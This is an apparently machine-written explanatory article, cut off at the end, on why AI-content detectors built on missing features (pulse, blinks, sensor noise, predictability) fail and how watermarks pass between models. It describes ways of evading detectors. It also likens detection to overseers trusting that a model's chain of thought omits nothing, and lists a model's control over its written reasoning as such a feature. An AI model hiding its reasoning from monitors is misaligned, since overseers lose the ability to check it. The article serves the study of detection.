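# AI detectors that rely on something generated content lacks, and why they fail

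## What does it mean to detect AI content by what it lacks?

Deepfakes are videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. Some tests for them pass a video as real when the facial skin shows the faint colour changes of a heartbeat. Seibold, Wisotzky, Beckmann and colleagues measured such a pulse in deepfakes from current tools and traced it to the person whose footage the software had copied (*High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, 2025).

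A detector is a program that returns a verdict or a score on whether a machine produced an item, such as a text, an image, a video or a speech recording. A generator is the model that produces such items, and its training data are the examples it learned from, mostly texts, photographs and recordings that people made. The pulse test depends on an absence assumption, which is that generated content lacks a certain feature that real content has. People who oversee AI systems make a similar assumption when they check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer or an action, and trust that the model can't leave things out or doesn't tend to.

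The assumption was common in early work on deepfakes. In *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, a survey of the field, Verdoliva (2020) wrote that computer-graphics faces and deepfakes "both lack the characteristic features" of faces recorded by a real camera. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) explained their pulse-based detector by comparing videos to banknotes. Genuine notes carry a mark from a process that forgers do not know. The paper argued that physics and biology leave a similar mark on a video of a living person, which generators cannot copy because they "do not know" how it works. Intel turned FakeCatcher into a product in 2022 and contrasted it with most other detectors, which look for signs that something is wrong with a video.

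Such a test is appealing partly because its designer does not have to study any particular generator. Ciftci and colleagues counted it as a strength that they looked for regularities in authentic videos "instead of putting some assumptions on the fake content". That fairly describes how they chose the feature, but the test's verdict still depends on an assumption about fakes, because a pulse is evidence that a video is real only if fakes rarely have one.

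### Tests for a missing feature and tests for a present one

Other detectors do the opposite and search for something that generated content has and real content lacks. The clearest example is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the maker of a generator adds to its output. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for images. One network alters the pixels of a finished image in a way that viewers should not notice, and a second network checks images for the alteration. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) treats detection as a statistical test between two distributions, one of natural content and one of AI content, and a watermark deliberately shifts the AI distribution to make the two easier to tell apart. A test for a missing feature relies instead on whatever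 gap already exists between the distributions, which nobody maintains.

A missing feature also means different things in the two kinds of test. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a machine made the image, but finding none proves little. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that a negative result does not rule out AI generation, since the watermark may have degraded, or the image may come from an older model or another company's model. In a pulse test, a missing pulse counts as evidence that the video is fake, and a detected pulse counts as evidence that it is real.

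Watermarking works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) sets out a voluntary code to help companies meet the EU's labelling duties, which apply from 2 August 2026. But anyone can run a freely downloadable generator without a watermark, and people who want to deceive have good reason to do so. Detectors that don't require the generator's maker to cooperate therefore remain in demand.

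Some detectors search for a trace that the generator leaves by accident. Many image generators first produce a compressed code and then turn it into pixels with a network called a decoder, which leaves slight regularities in the image. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that, for four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the version's own decoder separated generated images from photographs better than any of seven other autoencoders (an autoencoder is a decoder together with the network that makes the code). A trace so specific to one decoder is of little use for detecting images made with another. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, found the same weakness in classifiers trained on images from one older family of generators. The classifiers recognised that family's traces, and "real" became a "sink" class for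 everything else, including images from newer generators.

A trained detector often mixes the two approaches, and its designers may not know it. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) analysed one such detector, which had been trained on real photographs and images from an older generator. Its last step adds up weighted features, some of which push the verdict towards "fake" and others towards "real". Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 real photographs through the older generator's autoencoder and through that of FLUX, a newer generator whose autoencoder preserves fine detail better. The FLUX copies often scored higher on the "real" features. Training had built in the premise that fakes lack these features, although nobody had stated it. Rajan and Lee then retrained the last step so that only signs of generation could count, which considerably improved detection of FLUX images. However, a detector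 of this kind has the weakness that Ojha and colleagues describe, because it accepts as real any image without the traces it has learned to detect.

### How much a feature proves

How far a feature should move a reader towards "real" depends on a single number, the likelihood ratio:

P(feature | real) / P(feature | generated)

The likelihood ratio is the share of real items that have the feature divided by the share of generated items that have it. After the feature is found, the odds that an item is real equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

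Suppose that 95% of real items and 2% of generated items have the feature, a ratio of 47.5, and that the two kinds of item are equally common. Among 100 of each, 95 real and 2 generated items have the feature, so an item with it is real with probability 95/97, or 98%. The other 5 real and 98 generated items lack the feature, so an item without it is generated with probability 98/103, or 95%.

Now let generators change until 60% of their output has the feature, while real items stay as they were. An item with the feature is now real with probability 95/155, which is 61% and not much better than a coin toss. An item without it is still generated with probability 40/45, or 89%. The intermediate steps show how unevenly the two conclusions weaken:

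| Generated items that have the feature | Likelihood ratio | "Has it, so real" is right | "Lacks it, so fake" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47.5 | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 89% |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

As more generated items have the feature, "has it, so real" becomes unreliable well before "lacks it, so fake" does. The first inference depends on dividing by the share of generated items with the feature, so a rise of only two points, from 2% to 4%, halves the likelihood ratio. The second depends on the share without the feature, which the same rise lowers only from 98% to 96%. A newsroom could keep catching crude fakes with a pulse test, and conclude that the test still works, long after its "real" verdicts had become weak evidence.

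Inferring that an item is fake because it lacks a feature can also go wrong when real items lack that feature. In the BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*, reporters ran FakeCatcher on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It caught all but one of the fakes, but also labeled several genuine videos fake. Pixelation makes blood flow harder to measure, so the detector can miss a real person's pulse. In the example above, if only 60% of real items kept the feature and 2% of generated ones still had it, an item without it would have a 71% chance of being generated, instead of 95%.

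The even odds were also assumed for convenience. If only one item in a hundred is generated, then with the original figures of 95% and 2%, an item without the feature has about a 17% chance of being generated, so most of the items the test flags are real.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether known generators can reproduce an image. Its program searches for the input from which a generator would recreate the image, then compares the result with the original. If the copy is close, the program gives no verdict, since anyone with that generator could have made the image. If no known generator produces a close copy, the program certifies the image as authentic. The threshold is set so that at most 1% of the generated images used for calibration receive a certificate. This fixes the denominator of the likelihood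 ratio, but the numerator, the share of real images certified, falls with newer generators. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 37.2% resisted reproduction by a generator from 2022, but at most 2.63% resisted reproduction by generators from 2024. Suppose all 3,000 are real, 1% of fakes are certified, and an image is equally likely to be real or fake before the test. A certificate against the 2022 generator then makes the image 97% likely to be real, while one against the 2024 generators makes it only about 72% likely.

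Most studies report neither probability, because their detectors return a score and the user picks the threshold. Instead, they summarise performance over all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random generated item as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms on real items and misses on generated ones are equally common. A detector using only the feature in the example would have an AUC of 0.965 at first, and 0.675 once 60% of generated items had the feature. Readers couldn't tell from the AUC that most of the lost reliability was in the inference "has it, so real".

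Both measures also describe one particular collection of generated items. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that researchers usually test detectors on a narrow part of what language models can write, mostly answers to common and direct prompts. They cite a test in which the text detector Binoculars reached an AUC of 0.55 on text from Anthropic's Claude and at least 0.88 on text from several other models. P(feature | generated) is therefore not a fixed property of AI content, and it has to be measured again for each generator and each way of using it.

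### Inheritance, evasion and confounds

An absence assumption can fail through inheritance, when generated content has the feature because the training data or the input had it, rather than because someone added it to fool a detector. For example, a face-swapped video can inherit a pulse even if the person who made it has never heard of pulse tests.

Evasion means deliberately altering content to get past a detector. Verdoliva describes attacks on the sensor fingerprint, or PRNU, the fixed noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every photo it takes. Attackers have removed one camera's fingerprint from an image and inserted another camera's. Hashmi and colleagues tested evasion on a larger scale. They made slight, targeted changes to the pixels of images, and the accuracy of all twenty detectors in their comparison fell below 2%.

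In the same comparison, even with unaltered images and no attacker, the accuracy of the best available detector fell from 99.5% for 2022 generators to 76% for 2026 generators. Inheritance may explain some of the drop, but the figures alone cannot show this, because a detector that searches for an old generator's traces also fails when a new generator stops leaving them.

A confound is a difference between the real and generated test items that comes from how people collected or stored them. Rajan and Lee found one in a widely used collection of real photographs, whose creators had compressed the pictures in the WEBP format before saving them in another. The generated images in the training set lacked traces of WEBP compression only because no one had compressed them in that format. Detectors learned to treat these traces as a sign of a real photograph, so generated images became harder to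 detect once someone compressed them in WEBP too.

Confounds matter here because they can look like inheritance. Suppose that fakes in an old test set show no pulse and newer fakes do. Generators may have begun to carry the pulse over, or the old fakes may also have had one until heavy compression of the test files wiped it out. Showing that generators have acquired a feature therefore requires first showing that it used to be missing because of generation.

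### Features that generated content supposedly lacks

Researchers have assumed that generated content lacks something in every major medium. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, tested face videos for missing blinks and named breathing and pulse as other bodily signals that makers of synthetic video tend to overlook. Researchers expected different features to be missing for different reasons. Blinks seemed to be missing because of the photographs that generators had learned from, while sensor noise seemed bound to be missing because no camera was involved.

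| Feature | Medium | Why people thought it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like unpredictability | Text | Language models favour likely next words, while people more often choose unlikely ones |
| Sensor noise | Images | The noise comes from a camera's sensor, and a generated image has never passed through one |
| Blinking | Video of faces | Few of the training photographs showed people with their eyes closed |
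| Pulse | Video of faces | Developers aimed for faces that look right, and the colour changes of a heartbeat are too faint to see |
| Breath | Speech, and video of people | Breathing is involuntary and carries no words, so developers had little reason to reproduce it |
| Control over written reasoning | A model's chain of thought | Models wrote their reasoning to solve the task, and developers had not trained them to reshape it or hold parts of it back |

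## Why is a feature missing at first, and how does training supply it?

Generators acquire the features of real content because developers train them to match it. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every point in a large collection of text, and the training program adjusts it to lower its loss. The loss at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as density estimation. This stage produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text and approximates the distribution of its training text.

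Suppose that after the words "She took the", people write "bus" 70% of the time and "train" 30%. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "bus" 99% and "train" 1% does much worse, at 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever "train" comes up. Only probabilities of 70% and 30% achieve the lowest possible average, 0.61. So a model minimises its loss by matching how often people write each word, not by always favouring the most typical one.

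*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the general rule, in which P is the distribution of the data and Q is the model's:

average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and it does not depend on the model. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the data. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's text has exactly the same distribution as its training data.

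A missing feature keeps the divergence above zero. If a share p of real texts and a share q of the model's texts have some feature, the divergence over whole texts is at least p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)). For a feature found in 95% of real texts and 2% of generated ones, this lower bound is 3.5. It falls to 0.33 once 60% of generated texts have the feature, and to zero at 95%. The inequality holds for anything a program could compute from a text, including features nobody has thought of testing. Training can therefore supply the feature a detector relies on, even if the developers have never heard of the detector. The pressure may be weak, though. Spread over a text of 500 tokens, 3.5 is only 0.007 per token, so a model may learn many other things first.

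The formula applies to language models, but other generators are trained toward a similar target. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, learn the structure of their training images, so *HMARK* (2025) predicts that they will also learn a shift in that structure.

### Why a feature can still be missing

In practice, training does not reach the minimum divergence. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits the remaining divergence into a part that better optimisation could remove and a part that would remain under any setting of the model's parameters. A feature may also be missing because the data lacks it or because developers changed the model's behaviour after this stage of training, and the formula covers neither cause.

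If the training data lack a feature, a model that leaves it out is matching its data correctly. Early collections of face photographs, for example, mostly lacked closed eyes. Training on data that contain the feature fixes this kind of absence, and developers may add such data for unrelated reasons, such as using video to make movement smoother.

In other cases, the training data have the feature but the architecture blurs it. Many image generators of the late 2010s started from a short list of numbers and enlarged it, layer by layer, into a picture. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) tested the enlarging steps by halving the size of images and having a small network restore them. Both common enlarging methods distorted the spectrum, which describes how much of an image is coarse shapes (low frequencies) and how much is fine texture (high frequencies). *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies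 for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) focused on the last enlarging step, because earlier layers work at too low a resolution to hold the highest frequencies.

Such an absence is harder to repair with some methods than with others. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reports that an additional loss on the spectrum removed the excess high frequencies that some enlarging methods leave. It helped less with bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by averaging their neighbours and so produces too little fine texture. A generator can also avoid the problem by never enlarging anything. The generator in *Image Generators with Conditionally-Independent Pixel Synthesis* (2020) instead computes each pixel from its coordinates, and one version had a spectrum very close to that of real images.

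Newer image generators lose detail mainly through compression. *oboro* (2025) reports that the Stable Diffusion family compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each. The grid holds 48 times fewer numbers. The generator works on this grid, and no later step can recover what the compression discarded. The decoder that turns the grid back into pixels can blur the image further. *DGAE* (2025) explains that developers usually train decoders to minimise the squared difference from the original image. If a compressed patch could stand for several textures of grass, the decoder minimises its expected error by producing their average, which is a smooth green.

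Developers are removing these limits to get sharper pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX store 16 values per cell instead of four, which on the same grid cuts the compression from 48-fold to 12-fold. *DGAE* replaces the usual decoder with a diffusion model, which can produce one plausible texture instead of an average. *DA-VAE* (2026) adds channels for detail, and setting those channels to zero softened edges and erased fine textures. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) found that the compressing network also under-represents fine detail, so the generator gets too little of it during training. Giving the generator more high-frequency signal early in training improved its images without changing the compression. Consistent with this trend, photographs copied through FLUX's autoencoder often scored higher on a detector's "real" features.

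A feature can also be missing from the output even though the model has learned it. Users and developers often sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model has learned that people write "bus" 70% of the time and "train" 30%, it will write "train" only 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 3% at 0.25.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, changes the distribution itself, sometimes for good reason. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts its data well must state certain kinds of false facts at some minimum rate, so developers may need post-training to reduce these errors. Post-training can also remove variety. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *TextSeal* that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards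 successful outputs, already have collapsed entropy, meaning they concentrate probability on few tokens. A user may be able to restore variety just by raising the temperature or switching to a base model.

The features that stay missing longest are those specific to one physical object. A generator trained on photographs from thousands of cameras can learn that photographs contain noise, but any one camera's sensor fingerprint is far too rare in the data for the generator to learn to reproduce it. More data of the same kind would not change that. The fingerprint could appear in a generated image if someone trained the generator heavily on that camera's photographs, gave it one of them to edit, or inserted the pattern to evade detection.

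### Three routes of inheritance

Generated content can inherit a feature from the training corpus, from other models' outputs used as training data, or from the input that the generator transforms. The first two count as "inherited from training data" because the generator has learned the feature and can produce it in new content.

Some features come from the input rather than from training. The pulse in Seibold and colleagues' deepfakes came from the driver video, the real footage that a face-swap copies. The software only had to preserve small changes of colour, not learn anything about heartbeats. Similarly, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when its model Claude proofreads a person's writing, nearly all the words in the result are still the person's. Any human regularities in that text come from the input and would be there even if the model could not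 write like a person.

A feature in generated content can come from the input or from the training data, and its source affects what would remove it. Retraining a face-swap tool on different faces would not necessarily remove a pulse inherited from the driver video, but using a driver video without a measurable pulse would. Features of a single object, such as a camera's fingerprint, can also come from the input but are unlikely to come from a broad training corpus. To find the source, researchers can keep the generator fixed and change the input. If the feature changes with the input, it came from the input. If the generator produces the feature when the input lacks it, the training data are the more likely source.

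It is harder to show that a model inherited a feature from another model, because a model trained on another model's text has usually been trained on a lot of human text too. Text watermarks avoid this problem. They are statistical patterns that depend on a secret key, so a model that shows one is very unlikely to have learned it from human text.

### Watermarks that pass from model to model

In one widely studied scheme, a program combines the last few tokens, called the window, with the secret key and uses the result to place a fixed share of the vocabulary, often a quarter, on a "green list". It then raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks the next token. A typical setting multiplies their odds by about 20, so a model with no preference picks a green token 87% of the time instead of 25%. The list changes with the window, and readers do not notice a pattern.

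Someone then trains a second model, the student, on this text with the ordinary next-token loss. Tokens from a given window's green list follow that window more often than they would in ordinary text, so the student lowers its loss by favoring them too. It can do this without the key, but it has to learn the list for each window separately, since one window's green list gives no information about another's.

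Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They had Llama 2 7B, an open language model, write 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens, and trained another copy of the same model on them. They then had the second copy write without any watermarking program and ran the usual watermark detector on 200-token passages of its text. The detector gives a p-value, which is the probability of finding a pattern at least that strong in text unrelated to the key.

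| Tokens in the window | Typical p-value, watermarked teacher | Typical p-value, student | AUC for the student's text against human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed green list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.74 |

The watermark weakens as the window grows because the student has more green lists to learn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a one-token window has 32,000 green lists, and a two-token window has about a billion, most of which are rarely or never used in the student's training data. More training helped in a variant where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Five times as many training steps lowered the typical p-value for the two-token window from 0.1 to 0.012.

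Gu's student model was trained on about 160 million watermarked tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only a small part of the training data is watermarked, as might happen by accident. They called a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on marked text. Their teacher model generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a two-token watermark window. They mixed marked and unmarked pairs in different proportions and trained an older Llama model on each mixture.

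Running the ordinary detector on the student's text worked poorly, so Sander and colleagues designed a more sensitive test. They fed fresh watermarked text from the teacher through the student and counted how many of the student's next-token predictions were on the green list. This puts the student in the contexts where a learned bias would show. They scored each combination of window and token only once and skipped windows that had already occurred in the text, because a student can copy a green token from its context without having learned the bias. When they left out these precautions in tests based on generated answers, models that had not trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would falsely indicate that they had.

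The test can detect a small effect because it uses many predictions. Among 10,000 predictions, a model not trained on watermarked text should produce about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 43. If a student model produces 2,700, an excess of only two percentage points, the probability of getting that many by chance is a few in a million. In a single text of 200 tokens, the same excess is only four tokens, which could easily be chance.

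Sander and colleagues obtained p-values below 10⁻⁵ when they had access to the student's predictions and 5% of its training data carried the mark. When they had access only to the student's written answers, they needed 10%. Both figures assume the tester doesn't know which marked texts the student saw. A tester who had kept those texts could detect the mark at 1%, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰ using the predictions and below 10⁻¹⁰ using only the written answers. The marked data did not noticeably change the student's scores on most standard benchmarks, so its developer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

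Whether the trace can still be detected after later training depends partly on how sensitive the test is. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the watermark from their student model's passages. Sander and colleagues also retrained a student on human-written text, but they pooled many predictions in their test and still detected the watermark. The p-value rose only from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports a similar result for a different method. After continued training on 2.94 million unmarked samples, the p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

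Students can also pick up watermarks that favour no token on average. These schemes keep the model's probabilities but choose each token using numbers derived from the key and the window instead of random ones. The chance of each token is unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, but a company uses one fixed key, so the same window keeps favouring the same tokens. Earlier work by Gu and colleagues and by Sander and colleagues found that one such watermark passes to a student, most clearly when the window is short. In the 2026 *TextSeal* experiments, Sander and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. All three watermarks of this kind that they tested, including Google's SynthID, passed to the student, and the strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

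That test required access to the student's predictions, which a company normally lacks for a competitor's model. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, used only written answers. They compute how a separate small model would have to change to become more likely to produce the suspect's answers, and compare the direction of that change with the changes that the teacher's watermarked text would cause. They repeat the comparison with hundreds of decoy keys that the teacher never used, and suspect copying only if the real key matches better than nearly all of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark had a one-token window, compared with 29% for the earlier test. With a three-token window, the rates were 45% and 1.3%. Compressing the students or training them further by reinforcement learning did not remove the watermark,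 although continued training on unmarked data could weaken detection from the answers.

A student may acquire the teacher's mark without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, and the student still acquired the mark, in the form of its answers and its problem-solving strategies.

A model trained on watermarked images does not always learn the watermark. *BitMark* (2025) cites earlier evidence that watermarks did not survive when developers trained diffusion models on marked images. One explanation is that the new model compresses its training images and adds noise to them, which can wipe out a faint mark before the model learns it. The same compression hides fine photographic texture from a generator. *BitMark* alters both coarse and fine features of an image, and generators trained on its marked images reproduced the mark.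 *HMARK* likewise predicts that marks in an image's content will pass to the next model more readily than marks in a representation that model does not learn.

Models may more often inherit text watermarks by accident in future. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID, and that other large providers would add their own marks to comply with EU law. Future training data will therefore contain marked text, though nobody has shown that its share will reach the few per cent that Sander and colleagues needed. If models inherit such a mark, it will no longer identify the model that wrote a text. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a less cautious model on watermarked answers from a safety-trained one. The less cautious model then answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, and its harmful answers typically carried the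 safer model's watermark.

### The best that any detector can do

If generators keep moving towards the distribution of their data, detection should eventually become impossible. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) made this argument precise using total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Having a particular feature is one such event, so if 95% of human texts and 2% of machine texts have it, TV is at least 0.93. TV is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 1 if no text could come from both.

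Any detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all possible false alarm rates gives a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the ceiling on a detector's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error as (1 − TV)/2, so even an ideal detector would misclassify 40% of texts if human and machine texts were equally common. Useful accuracy requires a much larger distance. To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

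The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with small networks trained on artificial sequences and with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In both cases, larger models came closer to their training data. Real text has too many possible sequences for anyone to measure TV directly, so for GPT-2 the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Merging tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

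*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) links the assumption to training through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and concludes that detection works only until models come close enough to human text. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees a low TV only when the KL divergence is very small. To guarantee a TV of 0.2 or less, the divergence over a whole text must be at most 0.08. Because divergence adds up across tokens, a text of 500 tokens can have an average of only 0.00016 per token. At 0.01 per token, the total is 5, and the inequality does not rule out even perfect detection. A model could therefore match human writing closely at each token and still be detectable over a page.

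*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) bases its reply on this accumulation of evidence. As long as TV is above zero, the distance between collections of n independent texts rises towards 1 as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Suppose 60% of human texts and 40% of machine texts have some feature, a difference of 0.2. A detector that uses only this feature is wrong 40% of the time on one text. With a majority vote over texts from the same source, it is wrong about 15% of the time for 25 texts and about 2% for 100.

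Their experiments also support this. Several existing detectors improved from an AUC of about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the passages grew longer. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Combining two independent scores that each have an AUC of 0.73 would typically give only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up, such as reusing the same texts in different pairs, may have contributed to the improvement.

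Chakraborty and colleagues assume that a detector can collect many texts from one source and that these texts are largely independent. This is plausible for a social media account, their main example, but much less so for a single essay, whose sentences depend on one another. Their extended theorem requires more text when this dependence is stronger. *Who Wrote This?* adds that the error may never approach zero, even if longer texts contain more evidence. Mixed authorship also increases the amount of text needed. According to the analysis in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee when half of a machine text is human-like. If generated items have a particular feature exactly as often as real ones do, a test for that feature will fail however many items it examines.

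Both results also treat human writing as one known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that the distribution differs from person to person, and that a detector has no access to the one for the writer being tested. A teacher with one essay cannot collect a hundred independent samples, and may not know how that student normally writes.

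## Do text detectors recognise machine writing or assistant training?

The first widely used text detectors measured how unpredictable a text was. Their designers expected nearly all human writing to be unpredictable, so the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of a machine and did not need to know how a particular student writes. The best known was GPTZero, which gained half a million users in the week after its release in January 2023.

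### Perplexity and burstiness

Tian, in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, explains the two quantities that GPTZero computed at the time. One was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The detector runs the text through a language model of its own and notes the probability that this model gives to each actual token, given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

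perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The quantity in the exponent is the average loss that developers minimise when they train a base model, measured here on a text of unknown origin. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the writer replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16, so a single unlikely token can considerably change the result for a short sentence.

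In Tian's example, a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI" has a low perplexity if the next word is "assistant" and a much higher one if it is "potato". Tian offered 85 as a rough dividing line, above which a text more likely came from a person, but noted that perplexity has no absolute scale.

The other quantity, burstiness, measures how much perplexity varies within a text. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes GPTZero's version as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities, calculated with a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2. A passage whose four sentences have perplexities of 18, 20, 20 and 22 has an average of 20 and a burstiness of 1.4. A passage with perplexities of 5, 10, 20 and 45 has the same average but a burstiness of 15.4, so GPTZero would have rated it as more likely to be human-written.

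Both measures assume that machine text lacks human unpredictability. Tian explained that people's short-term memory discourages them from writing similar things twice, while models "formulaically use the same rule to choose the next word". But a fixed rule can still produce varied text if it matches how people choose words. Suppose a model continues "She took the" with "bus" 70% of the time and "train" 30%, exactly as people do. A detector that uses this model to score both human text and the model's gets an average loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8 for each, so it cannot tell them apart.

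Machine text becomes more predictable only when the generator favours likely words more than people do. At a temperature of 0.25, the detector's average loss on text from the same model is only 0.38, and the perplexity falls to 1.5. Perplexity tests therefore detect this stronger preference for likely words, which a low temperature or post-training can cause. A base model sampled at a temperature of 1 need not have it.

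Another weakness of these tests is that the detector has no access to the prompt. A story about a potato that manages a bank contains many improbable words, even if the assistant that received the request could easily predict them. The detector Binoculars is designed to correct for this by using two language models and taking into account how far their predictions agree (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *GPTZero*). The correction still depends on how closely those models resemble the generator. Adam and colleagues found that older open-source detectors did very poorly on scientific abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews by recent assistants. They attribute this to the old language models that some of these detectors use for scoring.

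### What commercial detectors learn instead

According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company stopped using both measures in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning system. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) and a 2026 test by the research institute Epoch AI still explain GPTZero in terms of perplexity and burstiness.

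The current GPTZero is a neural network classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Adam and colleagues combine public datasets of both kinds with texts they generate by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers. They remove formatting differences that would let the network separate the classes without learning anything about the writing. The network then learns to classify each document as human, AI or mixed, and to estimate the probability that each sentence is AI text.

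Its main competitor, Pangram, also uses a trained classifier. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) describes it as a language model fine-tuned for this task, with no perplexity, burstiness or other hand-made features. Pangram's makers do not fully know which patterns it uses. In The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*, chief executive Max Spero calls the classifier a black box that picks up on how a language model organises a document.

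Nobody building such a classifier has to state what machine text lacks, but the choice of training data contains an assumption of that kind. A well-trained classifier that has seen equal numbers of human and AI texts approaches this score:

score(x) = A(x) / (A(x) + H(x))

H(x) is how often texts like x occur among the human training examples, and A(x) is how often they occur among the AI ones. If assistants wrote all the AI examples, A(x) describes only how assistants write. If people write a certain kind of text fifty times as often as assistants do, any text of that kind gets a score of 1/51, or about 2%, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ojha and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

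The AI examples that Pangram describes come mostly from assistants. To train version 3 to measure AI editing, Pangram had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human texts using 303 prompts. It also generated a fully AI-written counterpart, or "synthetic mirror", of each human text. Masrour and colleagues analysed a sample of production training data covering 26 models. Most are commercial assistants such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the list does not mark any as a base model.

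### How detectors score base models

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested these classifiers on text from models without assistant training. The researchers took 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages from two public collections, which included scientific abstracts, books, news and encyclopedia articles. They cut each passage to its first sentence and had a model continue it. They used the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two open models with about eight billion parameters each.

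Each version wrote one continuation for each opening sentence. GPTZero and Pangram scored only the continuation, so the human-written openings could not raise the scores directly. Xu and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities as they are, and a cutoff that excluded only the least likely tokens. With human-written openings, the detectors gave Llama's continuations these average probabilities of being human:

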